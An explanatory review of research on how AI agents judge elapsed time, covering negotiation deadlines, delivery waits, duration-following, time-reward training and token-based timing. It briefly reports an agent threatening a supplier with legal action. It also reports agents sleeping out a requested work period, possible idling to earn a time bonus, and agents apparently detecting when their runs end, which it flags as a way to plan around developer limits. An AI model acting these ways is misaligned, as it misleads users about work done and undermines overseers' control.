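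Training helped much more. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the response people preferred over the one they rejected. All five improved greatly on the other 26 scenarios, so they hadn't just memorised the right answer for each topic.

The trained models may still have learned a fixed time cutoff rather than judgment. In every scenario the short gap is at most six minutes and the long gap at least an hour, so a model could separate them by calling the tool whenever more than half an hour had passed, whatever the topic. If people mostly wanted a fresh lookup after the long gaps and not after the short ones, this rule would also beat every untrained model in the study. The middle gaps are a better test because there the right threshold depends on whether the question is about share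 prices or baggage.

### Bargaining against a deadline

In TicToc, time matters for one decision, whereas in a negotiation with a deadline, every message uses up some of the remaining time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar had two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to agree on seven points, including salary, holidays and location. Each had a private table showing what every option was worth to it. On its turn, a player could accept the latest offer, make another, or walk away and take a less valuable alternative.

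The players had four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at a speaking pace of 150 words per minute, and both players knew this rule. The main experiment used the version of GPT-5.1 that ran ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations for each combination of time limit and information. The overall closing rates of 4% and 32% are averages over these limits:

| Time limit | Deals closed, knowing only the total | Deals closed, seeing the time left at every turn |
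|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0% | 8% |
| 5 minutes | 1% | 33% |
| 6 minutes | 11% | 56% |

To test whether GPT-5.1 closed few deals because it is bad at bargaining, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total and left the roles, values and alternatives unchanged. GPT-5.1 then closed between 98% and 100% of deals, and in the few failures one side had chosen to walk away. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so they offered about as many chances to agree. Poor bargaining should have lowered the closing rate under both kinds of limit, but the rate was low only when the limit was in seconds.

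The comparison is imperfect because a message limit is also easier to plan around. An agent can count to nine and know which message is its last chance to accept. With 40 seconds left, it can't be sure the other side will reply in time for it to take another turn. People would have the same difficulty, but none were tested under these limits, so nobody knows how many deals a competent human pair would close.

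Even without a countdown, a careful agent could have kept a running estimate of the elapsed time. The agents knew how fast each message used up the clock, and every earlier message was in their context. The messages in a typical negotiation came to about 630 words, or roughly 250 seconds of speech. An estimate based on word count would have been slightly low, because the model's own generation time apparently counted too. Qwen3-8B ran out of time after very few turns when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.1 seems not to have tracked the time at all.

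### Why the countdown closed only a third of deals

The tight time limits don't explain why only 32% of negotiations succeeded with a countdown. GPT-5.1 closed 99% of deals when it was limited to five messages instead. Its messages averaged about 90 words, or 36 seconds of speech, so five of them take three minutes. It should therefore have been able to close most deals within even the four-minute limit.

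The countdown changed the agents' behaviour only slightly. Their messages became 6% shorter, and their first offers were worth almost exactly the same. They accepted offers more readily. After adjusting for the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds of acceptance were six times as high as without the countdown. But acceptance was rare to begin with, so it rose only from 0.6% to 4.5% of messages.

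An agent that sees a countdown still has to work out what the remaining time means for its decision. For example, "137 seconds left" leaves room for about four more messages between the two sides, so an agent with a decent offer should probably accept soon. In a further test, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching—act with urgency" at every turn. This closed more deals than the countdown did, although it gave no information about how much time was left.

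The reminder helped, but it didn't make the agents better at judging time. It was the same from the first message to the last, so it may just have made them settle early. An agent given that instruction would presumably also hurry when it had a whole afternoon left. The test does show that GPT-5.1 could act on a deadline once the text stated what the deadline required.

A model can also do well against a clock because it settles quickly, even if it has little idea how much time has passed. GPT-4.1 closed 45% of deals when told only the total time and 72% with the countdown. With a six-minute limit, the countdown raised its rate to 97%. Its messages were slightly longer than GPT-5.1's, so it didn't succeed by saving time, but it was much more willing to accept an offer. The improvement from adding a countdown is therefore better evidence about time tracking than the closing rate alone. Most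 models improved with the countdown, but only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without it.

The countdown worked far better when Sehgal and colleagues removed the speaking delay and shortened the limits. With a total limit of 30 seconds, GPT-5.1 closed 1% of deals without the countdown and 84% with it. One possible reason is that "12 seconds left" looks urgent in any text a model has read, while "137 seconds left" doesn't, even when both leave time for only a few more messages. If so, GPT-5.1 was reacting to how urgent the number would seem to a person, as the imitation explanation predicts, instead of working out what it could still do in the time.

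### Waiting for a delivery

An agent that depends on events outside the conversation also has to judge when they will have happened. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business for weeks or months of simulated time. The agents ordered stock by email, and the supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date. On that date, the agents often assumed that the goods had arrived. But a delivery could come later in the day, after an agent had started work, so its instruction to fill the machine failed because the goods weren't in storage.

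The agents only had to wait a few hours or look for the email announcing the delivery, but some treated the apparently failed order as a disaster. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It then threatened legal action in daily emails, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Backlund and Petersson describe the same misreading of the delivery date in runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

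These agents had the date and paid attention to it, but they treated an expected delivery as one that had already arrived. A person who expects a parcel on Tuesday doesn't normally conclude at nine that morning that the shop is a fraud, because people know roughly how deliveries work. An agent needs that kind of knowledge to make use of the date.

The models in Vending-Bench date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones also have trouble with waiting. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as watching a share price and reporting when it reached $500. The agents could pause for any length of time, but they typically paused for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and so kept paying to look at a page that hadn't changed.

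GPT-5.4 did better with a different tool, which let it name the event it was waiting for. The tool watched the page and, only when something changed, asked a model whether the event had happened. On tasks lasting up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69 of 100 with this tool at a median cost of $0.48, compared with 56 at $4.65 when it chose its own pauses. Most failures with self-chosen pauses happened because the agent gave up before the event occurred. When it succeeded, its short pauses let it react about 16 seconds sooner than it did with the tool.

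The strongest agents of late 2026 still mistime actions in a simulated home. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Words to World*, used 15 household tasks with timing requirements, such as letting a device run for a set period or bringing a room into a target range by a deadline. Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the requirements on ten of them, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on eight each. The agents often scheduled an action, but the device or the room was still not in the required state when the time came. A heater that comes on at six, for example, won't have warmed the room by six. (With only 15 tasks, the gap between ten and eight means little.)

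### Reading the date and ignoring it

The clearest evidence that a clock reading isn't enough comes from *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents do read the clock. The paper uses conversations written in Chinese in which a user books an appointment and saves notes on how to prepare. In one, the user has a medical check-up on 6 May, with instructions to fast beforehand. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening, given what the agent knows. The agent, which can call a clock, should recognise that the check-up date has passed and that the record doesn't show whether the user went.

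The four models whose reasoning was visible nearly always called the clock when the question didn't include the date. Yet in 42 of the 92 replies written after these calls, they still treated the appointment as upcoming. When the models had the date, from either the clock or the prompt, they stated in their reasoning that the appointment had passed for 342 of 346 replies. In 116 of those 342 replies, they still wrote as if the user were preparing for it.

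The same four models got at least 69 of 70 plain questions about dates right, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the error. The error can also become more common after a longer gap, although an agent that took elapsed time into account should find a longer gap easier. When the software called the clock for the models, they treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of the matching 93 after 120 days.

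Putting today's date in the user's message reduced the number of matched replies with the error from 71 to 28 of 118. Adding a note that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. In their reasoning, the models had usually already worked out how the two dates relate, but their replies didn't reflect it. This counts against Su and colleagues' conclusion that working out that relation is the main difficulty. The note may have worked because it was part of the input and hard to overlook. The saved notes also contained a plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow, and a question about tonight encourages the model to repeat that plan.

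A missing clock therefore only partly explains these errors. A clock reading helps, but the model must also work out what the elapsed time implies for the user's question. To answer the question about the user's evening, it has to judge whether the check-up is over. In the other cases, it needs similar knowledge about the world to judge how many waiting minutes, seats or seconds still matter.

Stating the implication can also lead a model to assume too much. With the note, 54% of replies contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although there was no record that the user attended. The count came from a simple word match, so some of that wording may have been suitably cautious. Where it wasn't, the model made the same mistake as the vending agents, which treated a scheduled date as proof that the event had happened.

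A newer model can avoid the original error without a note. After reading the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash treated the past appointment as upcoming in 20 of 24 replies, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in none of 21. Both models checked the clock almost every time, so the improvement came from how the newer model used the date.

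## Working for a requested length of time

A user going into a meeting might tell an agent to keep improving some code for the next hour. As in the timed negotiations, the agent has to track time while it works, but it also has to keep working until the hour is up. In PHP Boy Scout's *Why can't agents tell the time?* (2026), a programmer recalls an agent with a ninety-minute allowance that reported after four minutes that it had used about fifty minutes. He suspects it had never checked a clock.

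Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call this skill duration-following, and it is the main subject of AgentTime. They ended each of the 222 tasks with the words "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a length of time such as 20 minutes, and a second sentence telling the agent to use that time to complete the task as well as it could. Each agent did every task three times, each time in a fresh session and usually with a request four times as long as the last, for example 1.25, 5 and then 20 minutes. Requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had requests of more than 8.3 hours.

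The timer again ran outside the agent's container, from the delivery of the task to the end of the session. The agent could read a clock but couldn't see or change the recorded time. Nothing made it stop at the requested time, and nobody told it to continue if it stopped early. A hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest time requested for that task. This cutoff was usually 32 times the shortest requested time.

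| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended too early | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended too late | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical deviation factor | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |

The 5% margin is strict for short requests. A 75-second run has to end between 71 and 79 seconds, and a single agent step can easily take longer than that window. Most of Astra's misses were small overruns, typically about 15%, and two thirds of them came on a task's shortest request. Sol was late on 91% of the shortest requests but on time for 64% of the longest.

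Fable's errors were much larger and went in both directions. On the shortest requests it usually ran too long, at a median of 1.8 times the requested time. On the longest it stopped early 89% of the time, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time, so a one-hour task would typically have ended in less than 20 minutes.

### One task at three lengths

The table below shows how long the agents took on cad-model, a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench.

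| Requested | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 13.4 min | 10.0 min | 5.2 min |
| 20 min | 15.6 min | 20.3 min | 20.6 min |
| 80 min | 20.4 min | 80.8 min | 80.8 min |

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko summarised this pattern across the suite with the same kind of logarithmic slope they used for forecasts, here of running time against requested time. Within tasks, the slope is 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. This means that when the request grows 16-fold, Fable runs 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times.

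Comparing runs of the same task is important because the harder tasks came with longer requested times. An agent that ignored the instruction would still run longer when asked for three hours than when asked for three minutes, because it had more to do. Without this correction, Fable's slope is 0.59, which makes it look far more responsive to the requested time than it is.

Fable adjusts its working time to the request much more when the task has no natural end, such as optimising an algorithm or training a model. On the five most open-ended benchmarks its slope is 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the other thirteen. In one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its working time grew almost in proportion to the requested time, but was only 30% to 41% as long.

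### Vierordt's law

Fable ran too long on short requests and stopped too soon on long ones. This resembles a pattern in human timing called Vierordt's law, named after Karl Vierordt, who published his experiments on the sense of time in 1868. People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, so their judgments shift toward the middle of the range.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko think the cause is simpler in Fable's case, because it mostly works for as long as the task needs, whatever the user requests. If a job needs 15 minutes, the run will last three times as long as a 5-minute request and fall far short of an 80-minute one, even if the agent judges time perfectly. This also explains Fable's steeper slope on open-ended work, where the task has no clear end point.

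Fable's estimates of finished tasks also support this. With time cues in its context, Fable estimates how long a run took to within a factor of about 1.4, so misjudging elapsed time can't easily explain why it typically misses the requested duration by a factor of 2.86. The researchers could test their explanation directly, because they also ran every task without a requested duration. If they are right, the runtimes from those runs should predict how long Fable works when given a requested duration better than the requested duration does.

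Fable can also wait, so some of its shortest runs don't fit. On one science question, it had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time was up. On one question in the harness comparison, it took 90 seconds when asked for 75, but only about half a minute when asked for 5 or 20 minutes. Keeping time for 20 minutes is no harder than for 75 seconds if the agent can read a clock. Fable may not have seen the point of spending 20 minutes on a question it had already answered, and many users would agree.

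### Starting to count too late

Fable can also finish late because it doesn't check the clock soon enough. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then wrote that it was checking "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window you asked for". It answered 15 minutes into the run.

Fable counted time from its first clock reading, which left out the ten minutes before it. Even measured from that reading, it overran about fourfold, because it spent nearly another five minutes on the answer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found the same pattern on another hard question, where Fable also did most of its thinking before first checking the clock.

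A start time in the prompt would let the agent work out how much time it had lost. That alone wouldn't stop the agent from thinking for ten minutes before checking a clock, because it gets no new reading until it stops writing to request one.

Fable normally runs in Claude Code, but that run took place in Codex as part of an experiment to test whether the difference between the agents comes from the model or the harness. Sol and Astra both run in Codex, so the harness can't explain the difference between those two. To compare Fable with Astra, the researchers ran each in the other's harness on 18 exam questions and 16 tasks with tools, using requested working times of up to 80 minutes. The table covers the 98 runs that each model completed in both harnesses.

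| | Ended on time | Typical deviation factor | Slope within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 in Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |

Changing the harness shifts either model's slope by about 0.15, while changing the model within the same harness shifts it by about 0.7, so the model accounts for most of the gap. The harness still affected how Fable worked on the exam questions. It wrote a median of 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex as in Claude Code, and answered 43 of 54 questions correctly, compared with 48 in Claude Code.

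Astra's share of on-time runs fell by more than half in Claude Code, but the harness may not be the only reason. The swapped runs went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, the number that ended on time fell from 12 to 7. Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds there, so one extra step is enough to miss a 75-second request. All of its misses in Claude Code were late, which is consistent with slow steps.

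### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. The researchers read the transcripts of on-time runs on tasks with tools, and counted an agent as still working if, during the last fifth of the run, its result changed or a job it needed was running. Astra was still working in only 11 of its 49 runs. In another 24, it was re-checking earlier work, and in the other 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a command to pause until the time was nearly up. Sol paused this way in 3 of its 13 on-time runs on these tasks.

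Across all 158 of Astra's runs that the researchers could classify, including exam questions, 9% ended in sleep and 47% in re-checking. The higher figure of 14 in 49 is more relevant to someone who leaves an agent working on a project for an hour. (All four of Fable's on-time runs on these tasks counted as working, but an agent that normally stops when it has finished has little occasion to sleep.)

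Re-checking may be worthwhile, since an agent that tests its code again sometimes finds a mistake. An agent that sleeps until the time is up has not followed the instruction to work for the full period. If there is nothing left to do, the most useful response is probably to stop early and say so. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave to future work the question of whether agents tell users that they finished early or waited.

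Astra may sleep partly because its harness makes sleeping easy. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examined Codex's source code in September 2026 and found that Codex gives a dedicated pause tool only to GPT-6 Astra by default. Linking this tool to the sleeping in AgentTime is a guess, because AgentTime doesn't identify the command the sleeping agents used. Sol also slept, and an agent with a command line can pause without a special tool.

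Sleeping at least uses few tokens, whereas an agent that waits by checking repeatedly sends its whole context to the model with each check. Relux Works describes a model in Codex that waited for other agents this way. The harness restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, and it reread between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time.

### Whether the extra time helps

The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the agent's score was the same at both for nearly two thirds of tasks. The score was higher at the longest request on only 23% to 25% of tasks. For Astra, it was lower on about 13%.

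Extra time shouldn't often make the work worse, so most of those drops are probably due to luck. Luck should also produce about as many rises as drops. Each agent did each task only once at each length, so nobody can tell which runs were lucky. If 13 of the 23 percentage points are due to chance, more time helped Astra on only about a tenth of the tasks.

Extra time was also unlikely to help on many of the tasks, because the agent either already had the answer or had no way of finding it. Across the three lengths, Astra correctly answered 96% of the GPQA science questions but only 3% of the questions in AssistantBench, a test of web research. Most of Fable's early stops therefore probably made little difference to its scores, but stopping early does matter on some tasks. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

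### Rewarding a model for using its time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work within limits of physical time. They first showed it examples in which a larger model solved problems with a timer it could check. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. The reward depended on the time used, t, and the limit, T:

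- Late: reward = 0
- On time but wrong: reward = f
- On time and right: reward = f + r + λ × sin(π/2 × t/T)

Here f is a small fixed reward for finishing in time and in the right format, r is the reward for a correct answer, and λ sets the size of the bonus for using the time. A correct answer at half the limit earns 71% of the bonus, and one at nine tenths earns 99%. The model therefore gains almost nothing by using the last tenth of the time, and it would lose the entire reward if it ran slightly over.

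During training, Ma and colleagues also multiplied the model's writing time by varying factors before reporting it, to imitate faster and slower machines. A model trained this way can't rely on a memorised speed, so it has to respond to the timer.

The model then had only three quarters of the time it had originally taken on each problem. The table shows how often it finished within that limit on AIME (a mathematics competition), the GPQA science questions, and MATH (mostly easier competition problems). Both kinds of reinforcement learning started from the model already trained on the examples.

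| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Examples only | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Examples, then the time reward | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time reward added only six or seven percentage points on AIME, which is two questions if the test had the usual 30, and nothing on MATH. On two of the three tests, ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers without a time limit, undid most of what the model had learned about finishing on time. Training for correct answers doesn't seem to produce good time control automatically, at least in a model this small.

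After training, the model also reasoned for longer when it had more time, which the original Qwen models hardly did. More time clearly improved its scores in text adventure games, where each extra move can reveal something new. It helped little on machine-learning tasks, where the first few attempts largely determined the result.

The bonus depends on elapsed time rather than work, so a model could also earn it by finding the right answer and then idling. Ma and colleagues don't report that their model did this. In one of their examples, it solved a geometry problem in 1.36 seconds of an allowed 5.31 and answered immediately, although waiting would have earned a larger bonus. But a more capable agent trained with a similar reward might well learn to idle.

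### Judging how much work is left

To use an hour well, an agent also has to judge whether another round of changes will fit into the last ten minutes. Lin and colleagues tested a similar skill in BAGEN. They recorded complete runs by five leading models on four kinds of task, then showed each model its own run up to each step and asked it to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

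In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high. AgentTime's forecasts lean the other way, but most of BAGEN's budgets are in tokens, not minutes, so the two results are as compatible as those of Bai and colleagues and Garikaparthi. (One of the four tasks, running a simulated warehouse, did have a budget in weeks, but those weeks pass in the simulation and don't depend on the model's speed.)

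The models were also late to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run the first time a model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Agents could therefore use their budgets better by acting on judgments they can already make.

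Training improved models' judgments of whether they could finish far more than their range estimates. After a small Qwen model was trained on examples from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its accuracy on those judgments rose from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further reinforcement learning, its ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models earned only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original one. An agent trained to budget for one kind of task may therefore need more training for another.

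### Where Astra's control might come from

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that reinforcement learning on tasks that include duration instructions could teach an agent to follow those instructions. This is a hypothesis, because their experiments compare finished models and can't show what happened in training. Others outside OpenAI have guessed that the company now trains groups of agents with a clock-time budget.

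OpenAI's documents neither confirm nor rule out these guesses. *Using GPT-6*, its guide for developers, doesn't discuss time budgets or working for a set period. The GPT-6 Astra system card briefly describes training and mentions reinforcement learning, but not time. The launch announcement advertises speed, estimating that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) gives advice on "managing time and cost", including choosing a suitable model and adjusting how much it reasons.

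The developer guide does suggest a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI describes Astra as better than its earlier models at following instructions and better than Sol at staying coherent during long tasks. An agent with a clock can follow an instruction to work for 20 minutes by noting the start time and checking the clock again later. The guide also warns that Astra tends to test code more broadly than a small task requires, which fits the many runs that ended in re-checking.

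Daniel Vaughan's *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) describes four changes to Codex from June 2026 that added reminders of the current time and a clock tool. One of them, rka-oai's *Add app-server current-time impl (3/n)* (2026), lets outside software supply the time before the model runs. Such reminders could help an agent that doesn't check the time. But they can't explain most of Astra's advantage, because Astra kept a slope of 0.78 in Claude Code and Fable reached only 0.23 in Codex.

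OpenAI's agents may also have had reasons to track time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation into agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. An agent that benefits from knowing its cutoff could learn to track time without any training on duration requests. The researchers raise this as a safety concern because an agent could use the same skill to plan around the limits its developers set. They stress that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence that an agent is evading a monitor.

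Giving Astra and Fable other instructions with exact amounts, such as writing 40 tests or making 25 searches, could help separate these explanations. If Fable fell as far short on those as it does on time, Astra's advantage would probably come from following instructions better in general. If Fable wrote all 40 tests but still stopped 20 minutes into a requested hour, training on time itself would be the more likely explanation.

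## Whether a model has any sense of duration of its own

GPT-6 Astra can finish close to a requested hour because it can read a clock. A sense of duration would be an internal measure that changes as time passes, even when nothing in the context gives the time. A simple argument suggests that an ordinary text model has no such measure, at least not in seconds.

### The same text at two speeds

When a text model calculates its next token, the result depends on its weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and on the tokens in its context. The time that passed between one token and the next plays no part. If a fast machine and a slow one run the same model and produce the same text, the model's internal state is the same on both at the end. Its estimate of the elapsed time can come only from that state, so it can't differ systematically between the two runs. As Garikaparthi puts it, the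 model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". (Rounding can differ slightly between machines, but that depends on how the hardware groups its calculations and not on how long they take.)

This sets a lower limit on the error. Garikaparthi's 200 tokens of code took 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another. Suppose a model has written that code and guesses g seconds, somewhere between the two. Its deviation factor is g ÷ 4 if the run took 4 seconds and 20 ÷ g if it took 20. Multiplied together these always give 5, so they can't both be below the square root of 5. The safest guess makes them equal:

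best single guess = √(4 × 20) ≈ 8.9 seconds

largest deviation factor = √(20 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.2

Other guesses only shift the error from one machine to the other. A model that always guesses 4 seconds is right on the fast machine and wrong by a factor of 5 on the slow one. If both machines are equally common, the geometric mean of its deviation factors is again 2.2.

If the slowest deployment takes R times as long as the fastest, the worst-case factor is at least √R. Anthropic's fast mode is a cleaner example than Garikaparthi's 20-second machine, which runs a compressed copy of the model with slightly different weights. Fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, which gives a factor of about 1.6. The 14-fold speedup OpenAI advertises for its Ultrafast mode would give a factor of 3.7. These figures cover only writing time, so a run that mostly waits for tools would vary less.

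The missing trace of speed can't explain all the errors in earlier experiments. GPT-4o overestimated how long its replies had taken by a factor of about five. An estimate based on the model's usual speed would have been much more accurate, even if it couldn't distinguish a fast run from a slow one.

### What the argument leaves open

Agents' estimates of how long finished tasks took show that an agent can still get information about time from outside the model. A timestamp or a tool's reported duration changes the model's internal state because it is text in the model's input.

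A model could also learn how fast it usually runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that training data with timestamped tool calls may teach agents how long tools typically take, and that agents may also assume some generation speed. Their experiments don't separate these possibilities. Either would help explain why Astra's estimates of how long finished tasks had taken, outside the science questions, were off by a factor of only 1.4 without time cues. This error could be below the limit of 2.2 because that limit assumes a fivefold range of speeds, and Astra's runs probably varied less.

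The speed a model learns in training is accurate only while its deployment stays the same. A provider can move the model to faster hardware after training, and the model would keep using the old speed until someone told it the new one or retrained it. Garikaparthi adds that newer kinds of language model make the problem harder. Diffusion language models, for example, refine many tokens at once, so the length of a text is a weaker guide to how long it took to generate.

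By this argument, then, a model can't detect its speed from the text it has written, but it may still be able to make a good guess at the elapsed time from the amount of text.

### Counting tokens instead of seconds

The most developed case for such a guess comes from Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*. Their Token-Time Hypothesis holds that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. They write the relation as:

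wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

The time each token represents differs between text a model reads and text it writes. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user takes 7 seconds to type a message of 110 tokens and later pastes one of 180 tokens in 2 seconds, so the time per token varies about sixfold. The model writes 125 tokens in 5 seconds and 250 in 10, a steady 0.04 seconds per token. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim mainly to the time a model spends writing, and they assume that its speed stays roughly constant. This assumption is reasonable within one reply but fails between deployments.

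Wang and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments on open models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen and QwQ) and DeepSeek. The first used 300 pairs of conversations with replies of very different lengths. For each pair, a model had to decide which reply had taken longer to generate. In some versions, they added token counts or made-up timestamps. The timestamps either matched the lengths or showed the longer reply taking less time. When there were no timestamps, the models were told to assume that the same language model had written both replies at a constant speed. When there were timestamps, the correct answer was whatever they showed.

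| Model | Text only | Token counts added | Matching timestamps | Misleading timestamps | Misleading timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 99% | 77% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 93% | 81% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 100% | 97% | 83% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 70B | 88% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
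| QwQ 32B | 92% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Given only the text, all six models beat the 50% expected from guessing, so they associate longer text with more time. They are less reliable at judging which text is longer. Telling them that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens raised accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. They then cited length in nearly all their explanations but still chose wrongly in 5% to 29% of cases. Giving them the token counts removed almost all the errors.

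The last two models in the table, which were the best in the test, reason at length before they answer. When timestamps were available, they stopped relying on token counts and almost always followed the timestamps, even when the two conflicted. This is the right choice, because a measured time is better evidence of duration than a token count. The smaller models' scores fell far below chance when both cues were present, which suggests that they relied on the token counts.

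### Shorter answers for users in a hurry

In the second experiment, the same six models answered 2,017 questions about everyday science, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Each question appeared once on its own and once with an added plea such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." Wang and colleagues counted the tokens in the replies and checked the answers.

Replies became 10.6% shorter on average for the everyday questions, 8.4% for the mathematics and 5.5% for the graduate-level science. Individual results ranged from 21% shorter to 1% longer. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets, but on the science questions it rose for all six models, by about four percentage points for two of them and by less for the others. Wang and colleagues call the adjustment "temporal empathy" and suggest that urgency may reduce a model's unnecessary reasoning.

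The adjustment is small for a user in a hurry. On the graduate-level questions, QwQ's replies shrank from about 7,100 tokens to 6,600. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait 131 seconds instead of 142.

A shorter reply also doesn't show that the model linked fewer tokens to less waiting. In everyday English, a quick answer is usually a short one. A model could shorten its reply without estimating time, because "quick" and "brief" occur in similar places in its training text. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility in their appendix and say that separating the two explanations would take more controlled experiments. One experiment could offer the model a choice between a long reply from a very fast machine and a short reply from a slow one, with the speeds stated. A model that chooses replies to save the user time should sometimes choose the long one.

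### The bomb game

The third experiment, BombRush, put a model on an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a hidden bomb. At each step, the model received the bomb's distance and direction and the seconds left before it went off, then moved one square. Every token it wrote used up a fixed amount of the 300 seconds of simulated time. In a version without a time limit, the model looked for treasure instead. In a harder timed version, the bomb moved and the model had to use a turn to find out where it was. The two smallest models couldn't navigate well enough to take part. The other four played 100 games of each version.

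| Model | Success: treasure / bomb / moving bomb | Tokens per step: treasure / bomb / moving bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% / 89% / 73% | 238 / 287 / 260 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% / 85% / 66% | 60 / 64 / 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 70B | 67% / 78% / 74% | 580 / 673 / 660 |
| QwQ 32B | 97% / 96% / 90% | 2,472 / 2,624 / 2,646 |

On average, all four models wrote more per step when a bomb was ticking, although a model trying to save time should write less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the timed games being harder. They put more weight on changes within a game, where Llama and QwQ wrote less per step as time ran out. Neither did so in the treasure hunt, so the countdown probably affected them.

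The first bomb game put little time pressure on the models. At the rates Wang and colleagues set, an average step took 11 to 13 seconds. The game lasted at most 20 steps, which would normally fit into the 300 seconds allowed, and few games ran out of time. The moving-bomb game allowed up to 30 steps, which created real time pressure, and between 10% and 30% of those games ran out of time.

With the moving bomb, QwQ mentioned urgency in 91% of its reasoning texts, and in 51% it noted that writing less would save time. In the easier bomb game, it made that connection in only 7%. Yet its average number of tokens per step barely changed between the two games, even though it noted the link between tokens and time far more often with the moving bomb.

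### Knowing how long people take to say things

None of the three experiments measured real elapsed time. The first scored models on the lengths of texts and on invented timestamps, the second counted tokens, and the third converted tokens into simulated seconds at a rate the researchers had chosen. In BombRush, the token count serves as the clock because the game defines it that way. The results therefore show that models can connect text with time when someone guarantees a fixed speed, but not that a model can tell how long its own writing took.

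Models could have learned to connect length with duration from human writing, since, as Wang and colleagues note, the number of tokens roughly matches how long people take to communicate. Their first experiment contains a hint of this. With only the text to go by, the models justified 26% to 44% of their choices by content, such as how deep or difficult a reply was. Difficulty slows people down, but a language model running at a constant speed takes longer only if the reply is longer. For five of the six models, these choices were less accurate than the ones based on length.

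Comparing replies of equal length would be a better test. A sonnet takes a person much longer to write than a shopping list with the same number of tokens, but a model working at constant speed needs the same time for both. If the model still picks the sonnet as slower, it is judging by how long a person would take. GPT-5 tends to pick the harder-looking task as the slower one, which suggests that many models would fail this test.

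### The pacemaker and the odometer

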